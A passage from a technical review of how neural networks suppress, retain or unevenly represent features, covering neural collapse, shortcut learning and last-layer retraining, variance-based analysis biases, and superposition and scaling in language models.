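Suppressed inputs can also keep affecting a network during training. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, kept training several small networks after they had learned their tasks. The networks' performance stayed stable, but their representations of the relevant inputs gradually changed. They changed faster when the irrelevant inputs varied more or had more dimensions.

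### Merged labels and neural collapse

Weak leftover signals can carry a surprising amount of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They paired unrelated classes, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 network on the five merged labels, which did not distinguish an aeroplane from a dog.

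A classifier trained well past perfect training accuracy often shows neural collapse. In its last hidden layer, the activations for all training examples with the same label come to nearly coincide, and the class averages become equally far apart. Complete collapse would erase every difference between the activations for aeroplanes and dogs, which shared a label. By the usual measures, the network of Yang and colleagues did collapse into five groups.

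Yang and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to split each group into two clusters. The algorithm received no labels, but it separated the original classes. They trained a linear classifier on these clusters and matched each cluster to the original class that gave the best score. The classifier identified the ten original classes in new images with more than 93 per cent accuracy, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

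The two findings are compatible because neural collapse is measured by comparing the variation within a class with the distance between classes. Suppose two merged classes sit at −1 and 1 on a line. Within each, the two original classes lie 0.01 to either side of the centre, and each has a standard deviation of 0.001. The variance within a merged class is about one ten-thousandth of the variance between the merged classes, so the collapse looks almost complete. But the two original classes within each merged class are 20 standard deviations apart, so a simple threshold separates them.

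The loss gives the network no direct reason to keep this distinction. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for detailed labels into two parts:

L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class

The first part measures errors between merged classes, and the second measures errors within them. Training on merged labels minimises only the first part, so telling aeroplanes from dogs does not by itself reduce the training loss.

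However, the distinction may be a by-product of the task. Aeroplanes and dogs look different, so a network that gives them the same label probably has to detect them separately. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and data in four clusters, two for each label. After training, activations were much more similar for inputs from the same cluster than for inputs from different clusters with the same label.

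If this explanation is right, similar classes should be harder to separate. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups. Bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but separate from buses and trains, and crabs and lobsters were also mixed. The original classes separated much better when the groups were random. So a network is more likely to keep a distinction the labels don't need if that distinction helps it predict the labels, which texture doesn't do in a task about shape.

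Yang and colleagues saw the hidden clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, another image classifier. How clear the clusters were depended on the learning rate and weight decay. In larger tasks, the collapse itself may be incomplete. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found only moderate collapse in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. At the end of training, the class averages still reflected how the classes were related in a hierarchy of categories, although this structure was fading.

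### Keeping irrelevant information out of the way

A network can also keep irrelevant information at full strength if that information lies in directions that do not affect the output. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. The names do not distinguish between individuals of one species, yet the model preserved differences in how those individuals look. These differences lay at right angles to the differences between species.

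Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, tested whether this arrangement matters for a network's answers. They used a game in which players see several arrow-shaped birds and must report the direction of the central one, ignoring the distracting birds around it. They fitted 75 networks to individual players' choices and response times, including their mistakes, and trained another 75 only on the correct answers.

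In the fitted networks, a linear decoder's accuracy in reading the surrounding birds' direction was poor in the first layers, rose above 90 per cent by the third, and fell somewhat near the output. At the third layer, the networks represented the central and surrounding birds along largely the same directions in activation space, perhaps because the same units detected any bird. In later layers, the two sets of directions were closer to perpendicular.

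When the surrounding birds pointed a different way from the central one, errors increased more in the fitted networks with more overlap between the two sets. The accuracy with which a decoder could read the surrounding birds' direction did not predict this increase. The networks trained on correct answers had less overlap and no such increase, even though their later layers contained about as much decodable information about the surrounding birds' direction. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the networks avoided errors mainly by keeping irrelevant information separate from relevant information rather than discarding it.

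## Training experiments with several useful features

Data often contain several features that predict the correct output. Suppose every letter about a dog at the veterinary clinic also has a red stamp on the envelope. The network could use either the text or the stamp to forward these letters correctly. Once it uses one, learning the other lowers the loss little further, although a network that relies on the stamp would need the text if a later letter had no stamp.

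### Redundant features

Hermann and Lampinen used their images of coloured, textured shapes to build training sets in which either of two features was enough to predict the label. In one set, each shape always had its own colour, and in another, each shape always had its own texture. They fitted their decoders to images in which the features varied independently, so a decoder could not identify a shape from its colour.

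One feature dominated in each pair. When colour and shape each predicted every label, a decoder could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape much less well. In two of the three layers tested, shape was harder to decode than in the untrained network. When shape and texture each predicted every label, shape dominated, and texture was harder to decode from the last convolutional layer than it was before training. The order was the same in ResNet-50. Training can therefore make a feature harder to decode even when that feature predicts every label.

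The dominant feature was always the one that a decoder could read more easily from the untrained network. When one feature determined the label and a second matched the label in 10 to 80 per cent of images, training generally left the second feature as easy to decode as before or made it harder. The second feature became slightly easier to decode only when the match reached 90 per cent.

An easy feature can also displace a more predictive one. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary inputs containing two features. A weighted sum of the inputs could compute the easy feature. The hard feature was the XOR of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and no weighted sum can compute it. The hard feature matched the label in 90 per cent of examples, and they varied the easy feature's match from 50 to 100 per cent.

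When the easy feature matched the label in 80 per cent of examples, the network already relied more on it than on the hard one. A decoder could read the hard feature reliably only if the network used it, and a nonlinear decoder did only slightly better than a linear one. When the network didn't use the hard feature, it had probably never computed it, rather than computing it and then dropping it.

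### Why the easy feature wins

The training signal helps explain these results. With binary cross-entropy, the correction from each example is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. At the start, q is about 0.5. If the easy feature soon raises q to 0.99, 1 − q falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the signal for learning the hard feature becomes 50 times weaker. The signal stays strong only for examples in which the easy feature points to the wrong label.

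*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for which feature a simplified network learns first. It concerns a core feature, which defines the label, and a spurious feature, or shortcut, which merely tends to accompany it. The network learns the shortcut faster early in training if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the input, and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature when α is 0.95, and about 1.7 times as strong when α is 0.8. The condition describes the early stages of training, so a core feature that starts slowly may still catch up.

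### Retraining only the last layer

A network can depend on a shortcut and still represent the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds and labelled as waterbirds or landbirds. In 95 per cent of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so the background is a good shortcut.

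They trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way and then froze every layer except the last, which computes the label as a weighted sum of the activations below it. They replaced that layer with a new one, trained on a small set of other images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. The frozen layers could not learn anything new, so any improvement had to come from information they already contained.

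The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handles worst. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and two text datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before and after retraining | Average accuracy before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
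| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they give each group its weight in the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

The small balanced set alone could not have taught the network the core feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6 per cent.

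Removing the background shortcut from the test images gave similar evidence without any retraining. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4 per cent on the worst group of ordinary test images. With plain grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 94 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds against grey.

### Where the neglected feature came from

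Kirichenko and colleagues started their Waterbirds network from a publicly available ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. When they trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, the ImageNet network reached 88.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Without ImageNet training, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9 to 53.9 per cent. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that training on a shortcut does not necessarily erase a feature the network already has.

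CelebA gives better evidence that a network can learn the core feature while relying on a shortcut. A network that started from random weights went from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent when its last layer was replaced, while the ImageNet network without further training on CelebA reached 73.1 per cent. Learning from scratch may have worked so much better on CelebA than on Waterbirds because CelebA has about 163,000 training images and Waterbirds has about 4,800.

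Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 as the shortcut. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a decoder could classify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone.

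When the halves always agreed, the networks got every mismatched image in the worst group wrong. A decoder could still tell 7s from 9s with 99 per cent accuracy, but some of that accuracy might come from general features for recognising digits. As a baseline, a decoder for the bottom halves was fitted to a network trained only to tell 0s from 1s. It scored 92.5 per cent on 7s and 9s, 92.1 on coats and dresses, and 61.4 on cars and trucks. The networks trained on halves that always agreed clearly beat this baseline only for 7s and 9s. For the other two pairs, there is no sign that training taught the networks anything about the redundant bottom half.

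### Replications and limits

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 44.0 to 89.4 per cent on CelebA but only from 31.4 to 41.6 per cent on the satellite images. On the X-rays, it raised the AUROC score from 0.688 to 0.716.

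Training methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts gave much better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. But after Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer, this advantage shrank to at most one or two percentage points. These methods had mostly changed how the last layer weighted the features and had hardly improved the features themselves.

They also found that a shortcut does not always suppress the core feature. On the image datasets other than Waterbirds, training made the core feature easier to decode in every model they tested. In many of the CelebA models, the shortcut, gender, became harder to decode.

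Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), a separate team, replicated the Waterbirds result in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and also trained networks to recognise skin cancer. Nearly half of the benign images showed coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. On images without patches, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent for malignant ones but lowered it from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent for benign ones.

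Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image activated individual units. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining the last layer could keep the lesion units and discount the patch units. But some units responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion only when there wasn't. Retraining the last layer can change the weight of such a unit but can't separate its two features. These maps are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores because they may be inaccurate, as Le and colleagues acknowledge.

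The composition of the retraining data matters more than the retraining itself. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported large gains even when the retraining data contained few examples from the worst group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no gain when the retraining data had the same balance of groups as the training data. They attribute the earlier gains to procedures that indirectly made the groups more balanced. They also found that neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on the four datasets in the table, so it could not have erased the core feature there.

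### How suppression and recovery fit together

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is whether the shortcut ever fails during training. Hermann and Lampinen made their image features fully redundant, so the one the network neglected could add almost nothing. In the usual version of Waterbirds, the background is misleading for 5 per cent of the training images. The network needs to use the bird to fit those images, and its large errors on them continue to provide a training signal.

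How well the core feature predicts the label matters too. *Freeze then Train* (2022) presents a theory in which ordinary training learns the core feature only if its noise, the part of the label it cannot predict, is much smaller than the shortcut's. If its noise is greater than the shortcut's, training can even make the core feature less useful. The bird defines the label in Waterbirds, whereas the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's binary task was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

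Earlier training and how hard the features are to learn explain much of the remaining difference between the results. A network pretrained on ImageNet starts with features for recognising birds, while a network with random weights would have to build an XOR feature after the easier feature had already removed much of the error. The studies also measured different things. Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a feature had become harder to decode than before training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether enough of it remained to support a good classifier, which is possible even when the feature has become harder to decode.

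Some networks fall between these cases. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape in 21 per cent of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34 per cent by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81 per cent, so much of the improvement depended on changing the earlier layers.

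### Equally important features with unequal shares

Even when a network needs every feature, it can represent some much more strongly than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks with a separate output for each feature, so no feature could substitute for another. The features occurred independently, and in most experiments training continued until the network computed all of them with more than 95 per cent accuracy on new data.

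In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Their measure works in the opposite direction to a probe and predicts the activations from the feature:

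R² = 1 − E‖φ − φ̂‖² / E‖φ‖²

Here φ is the list of activations with their averages subtracted, φ̂ is the best linear prediction of φ from the feature's value, and E is the average over inputs. The easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance, and the hard one about 5 per cent.

The layer had many more dimensions than the two it needed, and changing its width had little effect, so a lack of space cannot explain this gap. The share of variance a feature explains also differs from its capacity, because a feature with a capacity of 1 explains little variance if its direction vector is short.

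Learning order accounts for part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute the XOR of X and Y by checking for "X without Y" or "Y without X", or by checking for "X or Y, but not both". Each method produces different intermediate activity, much of which does not follow the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the hard feature's four inputs. The gap disappeared when they used this measure and the network also learned the hard feature first, but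 either change alone left a gap.

### Frequency, position and exceptions

Rare features also explained less variance. When two features were equally difficult but one was present in 50 per cent of inputs and the other in 10 per cent, the more common one explained more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they receive more training updates.

Part of this difference comes from the measure itself. If a feature is present with probability p and moves the activations by a vector d, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)‖d‖². If two features have vectors of equal length, one present in 10 per cent of inputs contributes only 36 per cent as much variance as one present in half of them.

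In transformers that output several features one after another, the earlier features generally explained more variance just before the output. Features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence, also explained more variance than features with only two, such as whether that noun is plural.

The easiest feature did not always explain the most variance. In image classifiers without residual connections, colour explained the most, as expected. In ResNets, shape explained the most, although the networks learned it last. Small networks trained with moderate dropout and the common optimiser Adam had a slight bias towards the hard feature. These exceptions make it difficult to correct for bias in a network whose features are unknown.

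### What the share of variance means

The network still used the hard feature despite its small share. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along either feature's direction, the network changed its answer for that feature and kept its answer for the other. A smaller move was enough for the hard feature because its two values were closer together.

A larger share may give a feature an advantage in later training, even if the original task needed both features equally. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that both features matched equally well. When the match was weak, the classifiers relied on the two features equally. As the match became stronger, they relied more on the easy feature, which was more strongly represented.

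### Principal components, regression and similarity analysis

Many methods for studying networks and brains treat the variance a feature explains as a guide to how much it matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can mislead researchers.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, the first two components formed clear clusters for the easy feature but showed almost nothing of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components in their earlier study, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its answers for the hard feature were no better than chance. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Adding more easy features to the task pushed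 the hard one into even later components.

Regression has a similar problem. Researchers use it to test how well one system's activity predicts another's, such as how well a language model's activations predict brain recordings. If the target were the two-feature network, a model containing only the easy feature could explain more than half of the variance, and adding the hard feature would raise the score by only about 5 percentage points. Researchers could hardly tell from the score that the first model lacked half of what the network computes.

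Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching their individual units. Researchers calculate how much each system's activations differ for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two sets of differences. The correlation is high if both systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

A simple calculation shows how much a strong feature can dominate this comparison. Suppose a network represents two independent yes-or-no features at right angles, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The squared distance between two inputs is then 10 if only the easy feature differs, 1 if only the hard one differs and 11 if both do. Across random pairs of inputs, these distances correlate at about 0.995 with those in a network that represents only the easy feature, and at about 0.10 with those in a network that represents only the hard one.

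The trained networks behaved much like this. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to one another, because they could compute it in different ways.

This also affects comparisons between brains. Researchers often use the similarity between two people's brain recordings as the highest score they can expect from a model. In the experiments, networks that computed several hard features resembled networks that computed several easy ones more than they resembled each other. A model could therefore reach the supposed maximum without computing any of the hard features.

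Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a different measure would easily solve the problem. Giving every direction equal weight would make noise count as much as the features. In the two-feature network, the output layer takes only two weighted sums of the activations, so at most two directions can affect the answers, however many dimensions the activations have. Causal tests help, but researchers often choose what to test by using the same methods that favour strong features. The easy feature still affects the network's behaviour, so the analyses are right about what they find but may be incomplete.

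### Homomorphic encryption

A system can use a feature without representing it in an easily readable form. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example, since it makes it possible to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step produces another encrypted result, which decrypts to the answer the ordinary calculation would have given at that step.

A simple cipher allows one operation, XOR, to be done on encrypted data. It encrypts each bit by XORing it with a random key bit. If the data bits are 1 and 0 and both key bits are 1, the encrypted bits are 0 and 1, and their XOR is 1. The XOR of the two key bits is 0, so decrypting the result gives 1, the XOR of the original bits. With a new random key each time, the encrypted bits look random, and a probe without the key could do no better than chance. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to any calculation built from additions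 and multiplications.

Lampinen and colleagues use the example of homomorphic encryption to show that neither the share of variance nor the success of a simple probe has to reflect what a system computes, not to suggest that neural networks encrypt their features. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar limits may push brains and neural networks towards simpler representations that are easier to read.

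## Measurements of rare features in language models

A language model's features are unknown, so researchers use indirect evidence of which ones it keeps. For example, they measure how the loss falls as models get wider, which facts models fail to recall, and how models respond to small changes in their activations.

### Two accounts of why wider models do better

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Wider models have a lower loss. Narrow models might do worse because they drop rare features (partial representation) or because they keep every feature but with more interference (full representation). Liu and colleagues used the toy autoencoder to work out how the loss should depend on width in each case.

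Suppose first that every feature needs its own dimension. A model with m dimensions then keeps the m most frequent features, and its loss is proportional to how often the others occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions, then

L ∝ Σᵢ>ₘ i^−α ∝ m^−(α−1)

Extra width therefore reduces this loss by a larger proportion when the frequencies are more uneven. With 50,000 features, widening the layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would lower the loss by about 18 per cent at α = 1, 34 per cent at α = 1.5 and 51 per cent at α = 2.

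Now suppose that the model keeps every feature. The loss from interference depends on the squared overlap between directions. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so if it points at random in m dimensions, each averages 1/m. Its overlap with another such direction behaves like a single coordinate, so the squared overlap also averages 1/m, and

L ∝ 1/m

Doubling the width then halves the loss. Arranging the directions carefully makes little difference, because among k directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((k − m)/(m(k − 1))) or more. This bound is close to 1/√m when k is much larger than m.

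Liu and colleagues tested both predictions in toy models with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions (m), using weight decay to control how many features the models kept. When the models dropped many features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When they kept nearly all of them, the loss was proportional to m raised to a power between −0.89 and −1.01 for three different frequency distributions. In smaller models that kept nearly every feature, the loss fell faster than 1/m when the frequencies were very uneven.

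### The output layers of four model families

Liu and colleagues tested which case applies to real models, using models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights and biases). They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which has one row per token. The model scores each possible next token by how well that token's row lines up with the final activations. The models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows can't all be at right angles to each other.

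Every row in every model had nonzero length, so by this measure the models had dropped no tokens. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

All the models shared the same values of C and a, but L₀ had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ is the part of the loss that extra width can't remove, such as loss from the unpredictability of the text. The best fit gave an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the width-dependent part of the loss by about 47 per cent. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models trained to study how loss depends on size and data, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

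The frequency of the i-th most common token was roughly proportional to 1/i, which corresponds to α = 1. If the models gave only the most common tokens their own dimensions and dropped the rest, their loss would fall much more slowly as they grew than it does. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models keep all their features in superposition and that interference is an important source of loss in smaller models.

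### What the output layer leaves open

The overlap measurements are weak evidence about training, because the rows of a random matrix would all have nonzero length too, and their squared overlaps would also average 1/m. A model may need a direction for a rare token just to avoid predicting it, since a row of zeros always gives a score of 0 and making a token unlikely can require a lower score.

Tokens are also a special kind of feature, because the output matrix has a row for every token by design. The middle layers may have no direction for a property like "is written in French", even if every French word has a row in the output matrix. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis did not measure the middle layers. They accept that the loss measurements support a link between superposition and width, but think the mechanism has yet to be established. They suggest testing whether interference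 predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

Overlap does not rule out dropping either, as the narrow models of Guo and colleagues showed.

Another problem with the fitted exponent is that larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss probably comes from having too few layers. If that part shrinks at a similar rate to the part caused by interference, the total loss could fall roughly as 1/m even though interference accounts for only some of it.

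### Separating width from depth

Two of the same researchers tried to separate these effects. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed the formula

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is the amount of training, adjusted for the learning rate, and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the width term to interference and the depth term to layers that each reduce the error a little, so that their mistakes average out.

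The formula fitted the Pythia models, but their range of sizes is too small to provide much evidence about width and depth. The Chinchilla models gave better support, with the amount of training data used in place of τ. Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, so these fits show that the formula is consistent with the data but don't show that other exponents would fit worse. They say that earlier fits with free exponents also worked well.

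If the formula is right, a model with the best shape for its size has twice as much loss from limited width as from limited depth. When the model is also trained on the best amount of data for the available computing power, limited width accounts for a third of the loss that scaling could remove. Interference would then be an important part of the loss, but not most of it.

The formula also implies that the best width and the best depth grow at the same rate, each in proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 combinations of size and shape, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew faster than the best width. Depth grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.46, which leaves width growing at a power of about 0.27. Liu and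 Gore's formula is meant for large, well-trained models, so the two results may not conflict, but the results from small models don't support it.

### The quantization model

On the rival account, smaller models do worse because they have learned fewer things. Its best-known version is the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. Ziming Liu co-wrote both that paper and the superposition study. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, predicting text takes many separate skills, called quanta. A language model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. Each new skill suddenly improves predictions of the text that needs it, but the average improvement across many skills looks smooth.

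*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a formal account of which skills a language model learns. If skill k is useful for a fraction pₖ of tokens and takes Tₖ relevant examples to learn, a model needs about Tₖ/pₖ tokens of training text before it can learn the skill. Among the skills it has enough data to learn, the model learns the most frequent first, until it runs out of parameters.

If each skill needs the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned is proportional to the model's size, N. With frequencies proportional to k^−α, the loss from the missing skills is then proportional to

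N^−(α−1)

This is the same sum over missing features as before, but the limit is now the number of parameters instead of the number of dimensions, which affects how to interpret the measured exponent. In the Chinchilla models, N grows roughly as m^2.5, so an exponent of 0.91 for width corresponds to about 0.36 for parameter count. The quantization model gives 0.36 if α is about 1.36.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictable Confabulations* that Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of about 1.24 for the skills of a Pythia model. That value implies a width exponent of about 0.6, which is too low, but not drastically so given how hard it is to identify and count skills. The scaling results therefore count against a model that gives each token its own dimension, but they don't rule out one in which rare skills are missing because there are too few parameters.

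The quantization model and Liu and Gore also predict different exponents for how loss falls with training data. With D tokens of text, the rarest learnable skill has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so the quantization model predicts a loss proportional to D^−(α−1)/α. One analysis of Chinchilla found an exponent of 0.35 for model size, which would imply an α of 1.35 and a data exponent of about 0.26. Liu and Gore predict 1/3. They cite two estimates from the Chinchilla models, 0.28 from the original study, which is closer to the quantization model's prediction, and 0.37 from a later reanalysis, which is closer to their own.

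### Do models learn skills one at a time?

The quantization model also has weaknesses. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that researchers have to find the quanta after training and that the quanta they find often don't match recognisable skills. The model usually treats skills as independent, although some depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A rare skill could therefore be learned late because it builds on other skills, not because it is rare.

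Superposition might also change the order in which a network learns features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a toy network to reproduce 1,024 features, each multiplied by a fixed number. When the network had a dimension for every feature, it learned the features one after another, starting with the most frequent. When the features shared 512 or fewer dimensions, their errors fell together, and the loss fell much faster in the middle of training. For one set of feature frequencies, the loss was proportional to about t^−0.09 without sharing and about t^−1 with it, where t is training time.

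This result shows that networks don't always learn rare features after common ones. But Chen and colleagues gave the features fixed random directions, so the network could not drop a direction even if that would have lowered the loss. The loss also fell faster than in real language models, where it falls roughly as t^−1/3 according to Liu and Gore. They attribute the slower rate to the softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities. The toy network had no softmax.

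### Failures on rarely mentioned facts

Language models are much worse at recalling facts that rarely appear in their training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues in which accuracy on rare facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. In the BLOOM family of models, this relationship explained 98 per cent of the variation. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, but that retrieving relevant text for the model helped when it could not recall a fact.

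These results fit the quantization model well, since under it small models would learn the common facts and run out of parameters before learning the rare ones. Similarly, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) found that small models with separate memory banks for rarely needed knowledge performed as well as ordinary models with twice as many parameters. Part of a larger model's advantage may therefore be extra room for rare knowledge.

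Interference could produce the same failures, however. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked the details. The topics ranged from broad ones with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. For the 16 models in the main analysis, they fitted

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a sigmoid function that runs from 0 to 1. Together, P and S explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality across four model families, and between 74 and 94 per cent within each family. In three of the families, a tenfold increase in model size raised the quality score by 0.22 to 0.24. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08.

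To explain this pattern, Smith and colleagues suppose that the signal for a fact grows with how often the fact appears in training, while the interference shrinks as the model gets larger. In this account, the model recalls a fact only if the signal is stronger than the interference, so a small model could have stored a rare fact too faintly to retrieve it. They present this as only one explanation that fits the data. They also cite work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. In those cases, the model may have stored the rarer fact even though it fails to produce it.

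### Missing facts and missing features

A failure to recall a fact is even weaker evidence that a feature is missing, because a fact usually links several features. Suppose that one of the clinic's vets, Dr Moreau, specialises in parrots. A network could have directions for "mentions Dr Moreau" and "mentions a parrot" but no weights connecting the first to the second. It would fail a question about Dr Moreau's specialty, although a probe could find both features in its activations.

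The references task has the same limitation. A model can recognise that a prompt is about biometric voter registration, one of the topics Smith and colleagues used, and still not know who has written about it. The benefit of retrieval makes this explanation more likely. A model that can answer a question about an obscure person once it has the relevant text must be able to represent enough of that text to use it, so it previously lacked either the stored link or a way to recall it.

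To show that a rare feature is missing, researchers would need to find that texts with and without it produce the same activations.

### Error correction around feature directions

Interference causes more trouble when a network computes with overlapping features than when it only stores them, because errors can build up from layer to layer. In theory, the network needs to suppress small disturbances while letting real features through. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two features.

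Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They used 30 short pieces of web text and, in most experiments, changed the activations at an early layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the activation vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. Small rotations had almost no effect. The researchers recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, both for single directions and for mixtures of two.

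If the thresholds for two directions are at angles θ₁ and θ₂, their model predicts that a mixture reaches the threshold at an angle θ given by

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. At p = 2, mixtures have no disadvantage once each direction is scaled by its own threshold. If p is above 2, the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

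One set of candidate features came from pairs of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction for gender. The 33 directions of this kind included natural languages, programming languages and concepts like wealth. Other candidates came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. These are the results for Gemma:

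| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

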